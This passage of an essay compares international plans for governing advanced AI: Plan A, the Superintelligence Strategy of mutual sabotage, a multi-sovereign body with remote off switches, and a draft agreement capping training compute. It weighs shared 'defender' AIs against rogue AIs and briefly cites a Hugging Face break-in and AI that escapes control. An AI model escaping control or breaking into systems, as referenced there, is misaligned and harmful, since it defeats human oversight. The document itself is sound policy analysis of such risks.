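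Slower progress and public research would let companies in many countries catch up. The United States would give up its lead in methods but keep an advantage in computing power. B would have less to fear from A's defender if it could build a similar one, though A could run more copies.

Plan A also tries to protect each side's position if the deal collapses. Kokotajlo says that a country a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033, because it would have many more chips. A deal that collapsed in 2033 would then have made the race more dangerous. The two countries would therefore make their new data centres easy for the other to destroy. American chips might stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and Chinese chips might stop unless the United States did the same. Or the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its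 own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's without attacking its homeland, though the staff would presumably destroy the chips before they could be seized.

If the deal collapsed, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had before it, but B would keep everything it had learned from A's published research. That is much better for B than freezing its programme and falling 18 months behind, as in the earlier illustration. But any defender running on the new chips would stop working, so each country would need to keep its defender on older ones.

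The deal would begin with the United States and China and grow within a year or two into a consortium of most major countries. Each government would regulate its own companies while the others watched. If a Chinese company tried a new training method that worried the United States, Washington would complain and might threaten tariffs. It would destroy China's computing power only if it feared an outcome worse than losing its own computing power in retaliation.

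### Would either side sign?

Friedman's main objection, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that verification can show whether a country is keeping a promise but can't make it want to promise anything. The deal would give China access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker AI that they control themselves.

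Kokotajlo accepts part of this. He says China probably won't want a deal while its leaders believe time is on their side and don't take loss of control very seriously. He thinks more incidents like the one at Hugging Face might change their minds, or they might realise that America's chip advantage will keep them behind. He is also willing to adjust the terms until both sides can accept them.

Such a deal may be hard to reach. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* reports one critic's view that China might accept equality in AI but not a deal that made American superiority permanent, and Plan A's chip advantage could look like an attempt to do that. The article replies that agreements often seem impossible until governments suddenly sign them. That is true, but other agreements that seemed impossible, such as the Baruch Plan, were never signed.

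The consortium's voting rules are another problem. If only the United States and China vote, nobody can break a tie. If other countries vote too, China could be outvoted by America's allies, as the Soviet Union was in the UN Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. Critics expect China to object to that. Kokotajlo admits the scenario is vague about how much power each country would have, and he thinks countries would settle most disputes through ordinary bargaining. But a government would probably want to know the rules before deciding whether to let a rival cripple its economy.

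The threat to destroy computing power may also be too weak. The researcher Tom Davidson points out that a country under nuclear attack has strong reason to retaliate, whereas a country that destroyed its rival's chips would see its own economy wrecked when the rival responded. China might therefore cheat and bet that Washington would do nothing. Kokotajlo replies that a strike should badly hurt the attacker too, because otherwise countries would destroy each other's chips over trade disputes. He concedes that they might hesitate to strike if a project seemed only moderately dangerous, but still thinks this arrangement would be safer than the present race. Friedman worries, by contrast, that vulnerable data centres would tempt each side to strike first during a false alarm.

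Kokotajlo says he and his colleagues put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it does happen, he thinks the chance of total catastrophe is roughly 15 percent. Friedman cites the project's estimate of a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. The scenario is also a generous test of the plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* notes that the United States makes only good choices in it, while other countries follow their usual incentives.

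### Deterrence by sabotage

The 2025 *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, needs much less agreement. It predicts that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens their security. They might start with cyberattacks and go on to bomb data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to seek dominance, because its rivals would wreck the project before it succeeded. The strategy calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

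This can work even if B doesn't trust A, as long as B can see what A is building and is able to sabotage it. But a project to build a real defender would look much like a bid for dominance. Both need a great deal of computing power, and both produce a system that can break into other people's machines. B might mistake one for the other and sabotage the defender, leaving A, and perhaps everyone else, without protection from rogue AIs.

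A defender could also make B's threat useless by keeping B's hackers out of A's data centres. A could then pursue dominance behind it. Soviet leaders similarly feared that the United States might attack from behind a missile shield. B's best chance to sabotage the defender would be during training, before A had copied the finished weights to other sites, so B would be more tempted to act as A came closer to finishing.

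B would have less reason to sabotage A's defender if the defender also protected B. Suppose B would lose 100 if A achieved dominance and 30 if B sabotaged A's project and A retaliated. B should then sabotage the project if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that the project is a bid for dominance. If B's own hospitals and banks relied on the defender, B would lose another 30 by sabotaging it, and the threshold would rise to 60 percent. The numbers are invented, but by the same reasoning even a defender under A's sole command might be safer from sabotage if it did something useful for B.

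The strategy would do little for weaker states. A country that can't sabotage others has to hope that the stronger ones restrain one another.

### A joint body with many off switches

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, tries to combine sabotage with joint control. An international body would bring most of the world's advanced computing power into a few closely watched sites and develop AI there. The plan resembles the Multinational AGI Consortium, but members would have more ways to stop the body. The body could use its most advanced AI only for limited purposes, including strengthening defences, so it might well run a shared defender.

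If the body misbehaved, a minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could switch off its computers remotely. In an extreme case, a single state with suitable missiles could destroy a site, and the body would build in remote places so that such a strike would kill few people. A faction that captured the body's leadership would therefore not control its computers for long, although it might have time to copy the weights.

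These powers would also make the defender easy to disable. In a body with ten members, any three could switch it off. If each member has a 10 percent chance of wrongly wanting to do so in a given emergency, and they decide independently, there is a 7 percent chance that at least three will, leaving everyone unprotected. If each has a 20 percent chance, that rises to 32 percent. The members could run the defender on separate computers that need more votes to switch off, but then a faction would have more reason to capture those computers.

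The proposal takes the European Coal and Steel Community as a model. France proposed the Community in May 1950, and its institutions were working by the summer of 1952. But its six members were on the same side of the Cold War, and none had to hand over a weapon the others feared.

The strategy's way of recruiting reluctant states could also increase suspicion. Britain, France and other European countries would warn other states, including allies, that they might act against dangerous AI projects outside the common body, starting with trade restrictions and going as far as missile strikes. The proposal presents this as self-defence, but an American president would probably see it as a threat, and might respond by hiding or fortifying the data centres that the common body was supposed to watch. The proposal's author is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

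### Making a powerful defender unnecessary

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* aims to keep the most dangerous rogue AIs from existing. Its proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI.

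The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods let people build the same AI with less computing power. The draft cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run too small to require monitoring could match today's smallest banned run in a little over four years.

Its drafters, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, don't think defensive technology would be enough. Some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may always be much cheaper than defending against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the better AI for a while before anyone has secured their targets.

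The draft would calm B by giving neither side a new defender. Other countries would have less say at first, because only the United States and China would start on the governing council. The drafters admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

The plan may already be too late to make defenders unnecessary. The draft warns that if somebody has trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would need to control how people use AI, which is far more intrusive than controlling training. The break-in at Hugging Face was not a catastrophe, but models capable of it would remain in use after a halt in training. Governments would still need something that could find and stop one that escaped.

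### When each does best

| Plan | Trust required | Speed against rogue AI | Who is left out | Main danger of concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared defender | Members must trust the system and its voting rules | Fast for actions agreed in advance, otherwise slow | Every non-member | A faction captures the joint body |
| Plan A | States can check research but must trust counts of chips | Fast at home, slow across borders | Countries without AI or chip industries, at first | Governments misuse the monitoring |
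| Superintelligence Strategy | Very little | Fast at home, unless a rival has sabotaged the defender | States too weak to sabotage anyone | A few strong states dominate the rest |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy | Members must hand over most of their advanced computing power | Fast until a minority switches it off | Few, if membership stays open | The joint body gets around its off switches |
| Draft agreement | Each side can check the other, but not perfectly | No new defender | Most countries, from the council | The United States and China set the rules |

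A shared defender looks best while only A can build a good one, because B would rather have a vote on how A's is used than no vote. Once B can build its own, it has less reason to accept the risks of sharing. A shared defender also does better than separate ones if most rogue AIs hide in countries that can't remove them, because a joint operation there is less likely to start a quarrel between A and B.

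Plan A needs both governments to be frightened while there are still years left to act. It also depends on AI continuing to need large data centres, which Kokotajlo says hold about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress. According to a reply in the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, based on the project's modelling, a secret project would have at most about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading laboratories had before the deal, and about a 10 percent chance of building AI that matches top human experts before 2040 without being detected. That chance would be much higher if someone found a way to train powerful AI on far fewer chips.

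If A and B can't agree on anything, they may end up with something like the Superintelligence Strategy even if neither chooses it. That arrangement would be most stable if each could see the other's projects clearly and neither had a defender good enough to protect a bid for dominance. The Multi-Sovereign strategy suits states that are willing to build AI together but fear the capture of a joint body more than they fear an hour without protection. The draft agreement could still be the best option if defenders built from today's models can contain rogue AIs built from today's models, since a halt would stop the rogue AIs from getting much stronger.

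Separate defenders would calm rivals most if each could protect its own country without operating outside it. Neither side would then need the other's consent to act. Whether this is possible depends on how well a defender can keep out a capable rogue AI that keeps attacking from abroad.
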